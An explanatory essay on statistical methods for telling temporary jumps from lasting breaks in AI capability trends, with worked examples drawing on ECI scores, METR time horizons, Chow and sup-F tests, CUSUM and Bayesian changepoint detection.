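# Telling temporary shocks from lasting breaks in AI trends

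## What a jump in an AI trend can mean

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often plot a quantity against time, such as the score of the best available model or the amount companies spend on computing, then fit a line through the points and extend it. This works as long as the process behind the points stays the same. When a new point lands well above the line, the forecaster has to decide whether the series will return to the old trend, grow at the old rate from a higher level, or grow faster from then on. Statisticians face the same choice with economic output and prices. They distinguish a transient shock, whose effect fades until the series returns to its old line, from a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process behind the series.

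A case from November 2026 shows the difficulty. The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), it and a model from OpenAI are at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score computed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Globaia, a dashboard that draws on Epoch's data, puts the best score so far at 174. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to data from 1 September passes through 168.0 on 12 November, and its 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from 164.5 to 174.1. The new score is therefore six points above the line and just below the top of the interval. The line rises by 14 points a year and would not reach 174 until about April 2027.

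If the series returns to its earlier trend, the best score in November 2027 will be about 182. If it stays as far above that trend as it is now and grows at the old rate, the best score will be about 188. If growth has sped up, it will be higher than 188.

Even the size of the jump is debatable. The last record in Epoch's September data is Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, from June. No model beat it that summer while the trend line rose to 165, so part of the November jump made up for a pause. The jump also compares numbers from different versions of the index. Globaia lists GPT-4, a March 2023 model, at 122, while Epoch's September table lists it at 126, a difference two-thirds the size of the jump.

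### Log scales and doubling times

Most AI quantities grow by multiplication. On a linear axis, such a series stays near the bottom of the chart for years and then rises steeply, so every recent point looks like a sudden jump. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Steady proportional growth appears as a straight line, and departures from it are easy to see.

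The doubling time is the time that the quantity takes to double. If a quantity $Q$ starts at $Q_0$ and has a doubling time of $d$ months, then after $t$ months

$$Q(t) = Q_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \log_2 Q(t) = \log_2 Q_0 + t/d.$$

The second form is a straight line with slope $1/d$. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the measure of that name, gives the same conversion. Halving the doubling time to 3.5 months squares the annual multiple, raising it to nearly 11. A fourfold jump is two doublings, equal to 14 months of progress at the slower rate.

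### Three quantities that forecasters extend

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model's chance of success drops to 50%. A model with a 1-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. The horizon's long-run doubling time is 196 days, which METR (2026) rounds up to 7 months.

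Equal multiples of time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and roughly linear elsewhere. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Estimates of the horizons themselves are also less certain than estimates of their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of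 2.3 in either direction.

ECI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, therefore places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form,

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s\,(C - D)\big),$$

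where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, $s$ a number for how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer fits all these numbers together, which is why an old model's score can shift when new results come in. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The scale is meant to be linear, so forecasters plot it on an ordinary axis, and at the index's launch 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rate of exchange the six-point jump of November 2026 would be a little more than a doubling.

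Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. It is an input, whereas the other two measures track results. Developers also learn to do more with the same amount of compute, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

### Processes that can produce a jump

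Write $y_t$ for the series at month $t$, in doublings for time horizon or compute and in points for ECI. Before the jump it follows a line with some scatter,

$$y_t = a + bt + e_t,$$

where $b$ is the growth per month and $e_t$ is noise. At month $T$ a point lands at a height $J$ above the line. Several processes could have put it there, and they differ in what comes next. (The equations for them leave out the noise.)

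The least interesting kind of jump is a single odd observation. Only $y_T$ is high, and the points after it lie on the old trend line. A scoring mistake can cause this, and so can test problems that leaked into a model's training data.

In a fading shock the excess is real but decays:

$$y_t = a + bt + J\rho^{\,t-T}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, about half of the excess is gone after three months. A burst of sign-ups after a product makes the news would fade like this.

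A pull-forward brings later progress to an earlier date. The series jumps, then grows at some slower rate $g$ until the old trend catches up:

$$y_t = \max\big(a + bt,\;\; a + bT + J + g(t-T)\big), \qquad g < b.$$

The old trend catches up after $J/(b-g)$ months. Chip sales follow this pattern when companies expect a price rise and buy next year's chips this year.

These two shocks look almost the same in records of capability. A frontier series (one that tracks the best model so far) cannot fall unless someone revises the scores, because a disappointing new model does not lower the record. A shock that would make monthly sales spike and then decline therefore makes a frontier series jump and then plateau. A fluke score can likewise remain the record for months.

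A level shift is a one-off jump that persists while the growth rate stays as it was:

$$y_t = a + bt + J \quad \text{for all } t \ge T.$$

The new line runs parallel to the old one. In a slope change the growth rate itself moves by an amount $c$:

$$y_t = a + bt + c(t-T) \quad \text{for all } t \ge T.$$

If $c$ is positive, the change in slope is an acceleration. A pure slope change causes no jump on the day it starts. The gap from the old trend opens gradually, and a forecaster with few data points may mistake the accumulated gap for a sudden leap. A lasting shift in level and a change in slope are both structural breaks, and a series can undergo both at once. Real changes are likely to be less tidy than these equations. Epoch AI acknowledges that its work on detecting accelerations assumed a single starting date, though a real acceleration might build up continuously.

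The last candidate does away with the line. In a random walk with drift, each value starts from the one before:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + u_t.$$

The series grows by $b$ a month on average, and each shock $u_t$ changes its level permanently because there is no trend line for it to return to. The best forecast for $h$ months after the jump is $y_T + bh$, the same as for a level shift, and if the shocks are independent, the uncertainty around it grows with the square root of $h$. A large $u_t$ is an unusual draw from an unchanged process, so it is not a break. Two forecasters can therefore agree that no break had occurred by November 2026, when the value was 174, and still disagree about the following year. The one who assumes a line with noise around it predicts 182, while the one who assumes a random walk predicts 188.

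### Lasting effects and lasting causes

People who call a jump temporary may mean that its effect will fade or that its cause will not recur. A cause that does not recur can still have a lasting effect. Suppose that capability $y_t$ depends on training compute $C_t$ and on everything else, $s_t$, so that $y_t = k\log_2 C_t + s_t$. If a developer quadruples its training budget once and then lets it grow at the old rate, $k\log_2 C_t$ rises by $2k$ and stays $2k$ above its old trend. This is a permanent level shift. The slope would change only if compute, or something in $s_t$, kept growing faster than before.

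Ideas work the same way. Once a training technique is discovered, every later model can use it, so a single good idea raises the level. It raises the growth rate only if it keeps leading to further improvements. That seems to have happened after the first reasoning models (models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer) appeared in September 2024. Epoch's fitted trend is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

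If a jump came from a one-time scale-up, forecasters have good reason not to predict an acceleration. They also have little reason to predict a return to the old trend line unless something else is true, for instance that the developer spent next year's budget early.

### One jump, followed for 24 months

In this example, a time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and has reached 1 hour when, in month 0, a new model quadruples it. The table shows the horizon in hours under several of the processes above, plus a case with no jump in which the doubling time falls to 3.5 months from month 0. In the fading shock, the excess over the old trend, measured in doublings, halves every three months. In the pull-forward, the horizon stays flat after the jump until the old trend catches up.

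| Process | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 14 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no jump | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Fading shock | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Pull-forward | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Level shift | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 16 | 43 |
| Doubling time halves, no jump | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 16 | 116 |

The outcomes at month 24 differ by a factor of more than ten. (The pull-forward gets back to 11 hours by then only if growth after the jump is slow enough, with a doubling time of about 17 months or longer. Otherwise the old trend is still catching up.)

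A level shift and a pull-forward look similar in the early months. At month 3 the time horizon is 5.4 hours under the level shift and 4.0 hours under the pull-forward, a ratio of 1.35. Between September 2024 and June 2026 a new ECI record came about every seven or eight weeks, so a forecaster would have only one or two new scores by then, each of them uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points either side of its score. Using the conversion given earlier, that is a factor of roughly 1.5 in time horizon, which is larger than the difference between the two cases.

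The acceleration is also hard to see because it stays below the level shift until month 14, even though it ends far ahead. At month 14 both reach 16 hours, four times the old trend. If a forecaster has no readings since month 0 and then measures 16 hours, the result could reflect a fourfold jump that week or an acceleration that began more than a year earlier. Formal tests for a break make the comparison more exact, but they use the same few data points.

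### Two ways of being wrong

A forecaster can mistake a surge for a new regime, or the reverse. In the example, a planner who makes the first mistake prepares for a horizon of 116 hours at month 24, when the actual horizon is only 11 hours. The old trend does not reach 116 hours until month 48. A company that borrowed to build data centres for the demand it expected from such models would pay interest for two years on capacity it could not fill, while its chips aged. A regulator who pushed through emergency rules would use up goodwill and might not have enough left when the capability arrives.

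The opposite mistake, dismissing a lasting acceleration, delays preparations. A planner who makes it expects models to reach 11 hours at month 24, but they pass that mark at month 12, so safeguards planned for month 24 arrive a year late. The same mistake affects people who build tests. A test suite whose longest tasks take a person 40 hours would last a little over three years on the old trend, but about a year and a half after the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are already getting harder to measure.

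## Statistical tests for a break

A test for a structural break compares how well two models fit the same data, one with a single trend line plus noise and one in which the line changes at some date. The second model always fits at least as well because it has more adjustable parameters, so the forecaster needs to know whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would explain.

### One line against two

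The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960. The forecaster picks a date, fits one straight line to the whole record, and then fits separate lines to the points before and after that date. For each fit, the residual sum of squares (RSS) adds up the squared distances between the points and the line. The Chow F-statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{one line}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{two lines}})/k}{\text{RSS}_{\text{two lines}}/(n-2k)},$$

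where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ the number of parameters per line. A straight line has a level and a slope, so $k = 2$. The numerator is the error removed per extra parameter, and the denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines.

In an example with 12 observations, one line leaves a total squared error of 1.2 and two lines leave 0.4. The split uses two more parameters and removes 0.8, or 0.4 per parameter. The two lines have four parameters in total, which leaves $12 - 4 = 8$ degrees of freedom, so the remaining error is $0.4/8 = 0.05$ per degree of freedom. The test statistic is $F = 0.4/0.05 = 8.0$. If there is no break, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance throughout, $F$ exceeds 4.46 in 5% of samples and 8.0 in 1 in 81. The forecaster therefore rejects the single line at the 5% level.

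All this assumes that the forecaster chose the break date without looking at the data. Usually, someone notices a jump first and then tests for a break there.

### Searching for the date

A record of 12 points can be split in seven places if each line needs at least three points. In 1960, Richard Quandt suggested computing the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest value, now known as sup-F. In 1993, Donald Andrews provided the general theory of how large this maximum becomes by chance, as Casini and Perron recount in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018).

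The corrected tables in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, show how much the significance threshold rises when a test searches a long record for the break date. With two parameters per line, the 5% threshold, converted to the scale of the F-statistic, is 2.99 if the midpoint is the only candidate. It rises to 5.86 if the break may fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, and to 6.40 for the middle 90%.

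A value of 8.0 exceeds all of these, but 12 observations are not a long record. The forecaster can roughly bound the p-value (the probability of so large a statistic when there is no break) without any tables. If there is no break, each of the seven statistics has a 1/81 chance, or 1.2%, of exceeding 8.0, so the chance that at least one does is at most 7/81, or 8.6%. The p-value therefore lies between 1.2% and 8.6%, and the forecaster does not yet know whether it is below 5%.

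*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a tool that computes the Chow statistic at every candidate date, then compares each one with the distribution that applies when the date is fixed in advance. Used this way, a nominal 5% test will find a break in well over 5% of records that have none.

Analysts exclude dates near the ends of the record because a line fitted to two or three points can have almost any slope. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out 15% of the record at each end. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) leaves out 10% and still advises caution about any break found near the edge. This makes it hard to judge a new AI model, since the jump of interest is usually the latest point. Hansen acknowledges that the search has little power at the end of the sample, which is the critical period for forecasting.

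An alternative test by Andrews compares the errors in the last few observations with those in every earlier stretch of the same length. If the latest errors are larger than nearly all the others, the forecaster rejects stability. But ten earlier observations contain only nine stretches of two, so the p-value must be a multiple of one-ninth.

### Thresholds from simulated records

Andrews's tables also assume regressors whose behaviour is stable over time. In a trend line the regressor is time itself, which only goes up. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which produces a threshold for the particular record by simulation:

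1. Fit one line to the actual data and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial record from that line plus randomised residuals. The line has no break in it, so neither does the artificial record, except by accident.
3. Run the whole search on the artificial record, with the same excluded ends, and write down the sup-F.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose sup-F is as large as the real one.

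A bootstrap can overturn the result of a break test. Hansen searched for a break in a seven-parameter regression for forecasting US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, just above the tabulated 1% threshold, which gave a p-value of 0.008, but a bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.106. The data covered about 200 quarters, far longer than most AI series, though the regression had more parameters to test.

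The right way to randomise the residuals depends on what is wrong with them. If some periods are noisier than others, the analyst can keep each residual at its own date and flip its sign at random, which preserves the pattern of scatter. This is one form of the "wild" bootstrap. *Testing Parameter Stability* reports that a wild bootstrap performs well where unequal scatter and strong dependence on past values make Andrews's thresholds unreliable. If neighbouring errors resemble each other, the analyst has to flip the signs of whole blocks of residuals, and a short record has few blocks. Twelve points make four blocks of three, which allow 16 combinations of signs. Reversing every sign leaves $F$ unchanged, so those combinations give at most eight different values of $F$.

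### Several breaks

A temporary surge puts two breaks into a series, and the trend after the second is the same as the trend before the first. Casini and Perron point out that a test for one break can easily miss this pattern.

Trying every combination of dates is slow, because a 60-month record has 32,509 ways to place three breaks. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, reduce the work with dynamic programming. The computer first fits the best line to every run of consecutive points and stores its squared error. A 60-month record has at most 1,830 such runs. The computer then finds and stores the best single break for the record up to each month. To find the best pair of breaks up to a given month, it tries each possible date for the second break, adding the error of the segment after that date to the stored error of the best single-break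 fit before it. It finds each further break in the same way, using the stored results for one fewer break.

More breaks always reduce the error, so the analyst needs a rule for stopping. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(\text{RSS}/n) + p\ln n,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and the lowest total wins. For the 12 observations above, one line scores −22.7. Two lines score −28.4 if the break date counts as a fifth parameter, so BIC selects the break. A second break would have to bring the squared error down from 0.4 to below 0.215.

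For so short a record, though, BIC is lenient. Working backwards from the formula, two lines have the lower BIC whenever $F$ exceeds 3.44, which is below even the fixed-date threshold of 4.46. In pure noise that happens at any given date in one sample out of 12, and a search over seven dates makes it more frequent. (Epoch AI has used simulations to measure how often methods of this sort go wrong on AI data.)

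Sequential testing is the main alternative. The analyst tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and stops when a test finds no further break. Casini and Perron report that simulations favoured this method over information criteria for counting breaks, but that it sometimes stops too early. They recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, such as five. They also mention a result that matters for growth records. Finding breaks one at a time works for shifts in an average but fails for breaks in a linear trend, whose dates have to be estimated together.

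### Joined lines and separate lines

Chow's test fits a separate line on each side of the breakpoint, so the fitted trend may jump there, change slope, or do both. A significant $F$ does not distinguish between these. To separate them, Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, add one term at a time to a trend regression: either a slope-change term $c(t-T)$, which leaves the two lines joined at $T$, or a level-shift term $J$, which leaves them parallel. A fit with two separate lines contains both terms.

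With few points after the break, the same data can support a level shift, a change in slope, or both. Suppose a long record has established the old trend precisely, and the three newest points lie 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 units above it. A level shift of 2.0 units leaves a total squared error of 0.50. A line that joins the old trend one period before the first new point, then rises 0.93 units per period faster, leaves 0.43. A separate line that starts 1.0 unit above the old trend at that same date, then rises 0.5 units per period faster, fits the new points perfectly. Twelve periods after the last point, the level shift implies a value 2.0 units above the old trend, the separate line 8.5 units, and the joined line 13.9.

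The form of the line therefore affects the forecast far more than the small differences in fit suggest, and an analyst may choose it by accident. According to the manual from Estima, an econometrics software firm, the Bai–Perron routine can fit separate lines or parallel ones, but it cannot handle a slope change that leaves the lines joined, so a user who suspects a pure acceleration would need another routine. A frontier series cannot drop, so if the separate-lines fit shows a steeper slope and a downward jump at the breakpoint, the joined version is more believable.

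Growth may also speed up gradually, without a breakpoint. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that when the true trend is a smooth upward curve, a break test with enough data will reject a constant slope and report a break date, even though no break occurred. Vera-Valdés tests for curvature directly by adding a term such as $t^2$ or $t\log t$ to the linear trend. In temperature data since 1970, these two terms have a correlation of 0.97 once the linear trend is removed, so they detect nearly the same curvature, but they diverge when extended into the future. AI forecasters who find that a curve fits better than a line face the same problem when choosing which curve to extend.

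### Breaks and random walks

So far the tests have taken for granted that a stable line exists and that the errors around it are independent. In a random walk neither is true. Economists argued for years over which description suits output and employment, using regressions of the form

$$y_t = \mu + \beta t + \alpha y_{t-1} + e_t.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, a shock's effect is multiplied by $\alpha$ each period, so it fades and the series returns to its trend line. If $\alpha$ equals 1, the series has a unit root and the shock's effect is permanent, as in a random walk. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found that they could not rule out $\alpha = 1$ for most of 14 long US economic series, and many readers inferred that shocks to the economy are permanent.

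Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that one break in the trend can produce the same finding. If a series stays close to a trend line for decades, then drops to a lower parallel line and stays close to that, a single line fitted to the whole record passes below most of the early points and above most of the later ones. The errors keep the same sign for years, as they do in a random walk, and the estimate of $\alpha$ rises towards 1. In an earlier version, *The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1987) rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 series after allowing for a fall in level in 1929. Perron also rejected it for postwar US output after allowing the slope to change after 1973. On this reading, only the Great Crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

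The weak point of Perron's analysis was that it treated the break dates, 1929 and 1973, as given, when they were attractive candidates because everyone knew what had followed. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, repeated the analysis but estimated the date from the data and raised the threshold for rejecting a unit root to account for this. The evidence against a unit root weakened for many of the series but strengthened for several, including industrial production and real output. Banerjee and colleagues also let the data choose the date when they studied the postwar output of seven countries, and found that only Japan's output followed a stable trend line with a break. Three of the others looked like random walks whose average growth had fallen in the early 1970s.

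A forecaster who dates a break in AI capability to September 2024, because the first reasoning model came out then, has the same problem as Perron. The release is a plausible reason to choose that date, but the forecaster knows this only from what later models achieved. The fixed-date threshold of 4.46 is therefore too easy to pass.

The opposite mistake, seeing a lasting break where there is none, is at least as easy to make. When errors persist, a run of high values after some date looks like a new regime, and each point seems to confirm the last. If each error carries over half of the previous one, twelve errors give about as much information about their average as four independent errors. When Vera-Valdés simulated monthly temperatures with persistence like that in the real data, the 5% threshold for the curvature statistic rose from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. AI records also have sources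 of persistence, since successive models from one developer often share data and methods, and sometimes a base model.

Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that work whether or not the series has a unit root. One of them blends a regression on the levels of the series with a regression on the changes from one period to the next. An acceleration causes a lasting increase in the average change. A level shift produces a single large change, which can't be distinguished from an ordinary large shock if the series is a random walk.

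### Classifying a shock by what follows

*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chung Chen and Lon-Mu Liu, 1993) sets out a procedure for classifying shocks by the path the series takes afterwards. It starts from a model of the series' ordinary behaviour and allows four types of shock. Three match processes described earlier: the additive outlier (a single odd observation), the temporary change (a fading shock) and the level shift. Analysts usually set the decay factor of a temporary change to 0.7, so about a third of the effect remains after three periods. The fourth type, the innovational outlier, spreads as ordinary shocks to the series do, so it fades in a series that returns to its trend line and lasts in a random walk.

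The computer estimates the size of each type of shock at each date and divides it by its standard error. If the largest ratio passes a threshold, often about 3, it subtracts that shock's effect and searches again. When no ratio passes the threshold, it estimates all the effects and the underlying model together and drops any effects that are no longer significant.

This classification is impossible at the newest observation because the types differ only in their effects on later observations, so they all fit equally well. After a jump three times as large as the usual scatter, the values predicted by a temporary change and a level shift differ by 0.9 units of scatter at the next observation, 1.5 at the second and 2.0 at the third. One more observation therefore does little to distinguish them, but three help a good deal. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a new record every seven or eight weeks,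 so three more take about five months.

The routine also requires a series that can go down, such as monthly revenue or the average score of all models released in a quarter. A frontier series cannot go down, so a temporary change leaves a plateau that the routine could easily misclassify.

### Watching a series as data arrive

Tests on a finished record are poorly suited to a forecaster who checks again after every release. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so someone who keeps rerunning a 5% test will eventually find a break in data that has none. Vera-Valdés tested temperature series for acceleration over 432 overlapping windows, each a month longer than the last, and used a bootstrap to set a threshold for the largest statistic across all of them. Even with that correction, the detection date varied with the data source. The test with the $t\log t$ term first detected acceleration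 in mid-2023 in one series and mid-2024 in another, and had not detected it in two others by the end of 2025.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simpler method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Let $z_t$ be the gap between a new observation and its forecast, divided by the usual scatter. The monitor updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

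and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The allowance $\kappa$, often 0.5, stops small gaps from piling up. Gaps of 1.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 1.7 take the sum from 0 to 1.0, 1.3, 2.8 and 4.0. None of them is extraordinary alone, but a limit of 4 now triggers the alarm.

The limit sets the trade between delay and false alarms. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed gaps gives these averages for $\kappa = 0.5$ and a lasting shift equal to one unit of scatter:

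| Limit $h$ | Observations between false alarms | Observations until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 940 | 10.3 |

A factory that measures a part every minute collects ten observations in ten minutes, but for capability records, even the 8.3 observations in the middle row take more than a year. A forecaster who wants a warning within about eight months has to use the limit of 2 and accept a false alarm every 39 records on average, or about once in five or six years.

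Casini and Perron warn that some break tests, including CUSUM-type tests, can lose power as the break gets larger, because the break itself inflates the estimated noise. Estimating the noise from data before the suspected break avoids this.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replace the alarm with a running probability. Their algorithm tracks the run length, meaning the time since the last changepoint, and holds a probability for every possible value of it. When an observation arrives, the algorithm

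- computes how likely that value was under each run length, using only the data from that run;
- multiplies each run length's probability by the result;
- divides what remains between "the run continues" and "a new run starts here", in proportions set by a hazard rate;
- rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The hazard rate is the assumed chance of a changepoint at each step. A rate of 1/250, used for 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, implies a change every 250 observations on average.

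The arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand for a single jump. Suppose that the hazard rate is 1/20 and the new point lies three units of scatter above a well-established trend. Before the point arrived, the odds of a break just ahead of it were 1 to 19. Under the old trend such a value is rare. Under a new regime, whose level could be almost anything, it is unremarkable; if the forecast for a new regime is five times as wide as the usual scatter, the value is about 15 times as likely as under the old trend. The odds become 15 to 19, a 44% probability of a break. If the next point also lies three units above the old trend, the probability rises to 98%, and if it falls back to the trend, it drops to 6%. (This leaves out the small chance of a second break in between.)

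A hazard rate of 1/100 would have given 13% after the first point instead of 44%. Raising the assumed rate brings earlier detection but more false alarms, as lowering the limit does in CUSUM. AI records are too short to show how often breaks occur, so forecasters have to take the rate from elsewhere or try several. The basic algorithm also treats the parameters of a new run as unrelated to those of the previous run. A forecaster who applies it to growth rates would discard everything learnt about the previous slope as soon as a break seems likely. Adams and MacKay note that predictions become less certain immediately after a changepoint.

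### Cause and duration

Attributing a break to an event requires a date, and the date is often uncertain. For the GDP regression, Hansen's best estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011. But the volatility of GDP broke sharply in 1983, and the first method dated that break to within about half a year. A three-year interval around a break in AI capability could include the first reasoning models, several rounds of larger training budgets and a change of benchmarks.

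A statistical test can date a break precisely without showing what caused it. Adams and MacKay marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on a chart of British mining disasters, but their algorithm used only the dates of explosions. Establishing whether the Act made mines safer requires evidence about inspections, ventilation and working practices. For an AI series, the corresponding evidence is about training methods, budgets and whether the AI tests themselves changed.

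The statistics also don't show how long a break will last. A large $F$ means that the points after the break do not fit the old line, which can happen whether the new regime will last for decades or is about to end. Perron could describe the 1973 slowdown as persistent because he had well over a decade of later data. The Bayesian method does forecast duration, but the forecast comes from the hazard rate that the user put in. At a rate of 1/20 per record, a newly detected regime has a 60% chance of surviving ten more records, whatever the size of the jump that revealed it.

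## How much can be detected in short, noisy records

Measuring how often a test for breaks goes wrong requires knowing the true growth rates. These are unknown in real AI records, but an analyst can set them in a simulation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, simulates accelerations in AI capability.

### Simulated accelerations

The researchers simulated models whose capability rises along a straight line, with random scatter, until a date such as the start of 2027, when the line becomes steeper. In the paper's example settings, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Without an acceleration, capability rises by 3.5 units over the decade, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05 units. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Thirty simulated benchmarks get harder at the original pace throughout.

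Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores below 5% or above 95% and estimated each model's capability from the rest, as they would for real models. They then fitted a trend with one breakpoint, mainly to the frontier models, and let the computer choose the date. If the slope after the breakpoint, divided by the slope before it, exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected. (On real data they used a threshold of 2, and the ratio came to 1.95.)

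The researchers tested accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, with noise from half to four times a baseline level and either all models or only a quarter of them speeding up. At baseline noise, with all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

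The researchers also ran the method on records that contained no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation window. They therefore recommend using it as a monitoring tool, combined with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They also call it ad hoc and suggest that methods from time-series statistics or sequential testing might do better. Epoch AI described the detection as reliable and as a possible early warning in its summary for general readers, but left out the false positives.

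The rule probably produces false positives partly because it ignores how uncertain the slopes are. A slope fitted to a few months of models can easily be twice the old one by chance, but the rule treats it the same as a slope fitted to two years of data. A higher threshold would cause fewer false positives but miss more real accelerations. Even with a threshold of 2, any single check would miss a true doubling of pace about half the time.

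### What an alarm is worth

A forecaster who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that progress has really accelerated. This depends partly on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose the forecaster thought there was a 20% chance of one in a given period, and the method detects 90% of real accelerations. (The 90% is an assumption, as the paper gives no overall detection rate.) In 1,000 such periods, 200 contain an acceleration and the method reports 180 of them. The other 800 contain none, but with a false-positive rate of 38% the method raises 304 alarms there too. Only 180 of the 484 alarms are real:

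$$P(\text{acceleration} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.38 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence. The method raises no alarm in 20 of the periods with an acceleration and 496 of the periods without one, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of an acceleration from 20% to about 4%.

The table gives the probability after an alarm for other starting points and false-positive rates, still assuming 90% detection.

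| Probability beforehand | 5% false positives | 14% | 38% | 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 82% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Running the method again a month later adds little evidence. Two independent alarms would raise the probability from 20% to 58%, but consecutive monthly runs share nearly all their data, so a false alarm is likely to repeat. An alarm from a different set of tasks would add more.

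### How long a new slope takes to confirm

A forecaster can also calculate how long it takes to confirm a change of slope. Ecologists do similar calculations when they plan surveys of animal populations. *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1987) shows how to find the number of regularly spaced samples a regression needs to detect a rise or fall in abundance.

Suppose that $n$ models come out at even intervals over $T$ years, each with independent scatter of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the new trend. The variance of the fitted slope is

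$$\text{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2} \approx \frac{12\sigma^2}{nT^2},$$

because dates spread evenly over $T$ years have an average squared distance of $T^2/12$ from their midpoint. If $r$ frontier models come out each year, then $n = rT$ and the variance is $12\sigma^2/(rT^3)$. Time appears cubed because a longer wait brings more models and also spreads them further apart.

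A time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows by 1.71 doublings a year, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows by 3.43. The gap, $D$, is 1.71. If the forecaster already knows the old slope and wants the gap to equal two standard errors, the wait is

$$T = \left(\frac{48\,\sigma^2}{r\,D^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Half a doubling is a reasonable value for the scatter. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of 2 in each direction. This is one doubling either way, and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way. With ten frontier models a year,

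$$T = \left(\frac{48 \times 0.25}{10 \times 1.71^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.74 \text{ years},$$

or about 9 months, by which time seven or eight models have come out.

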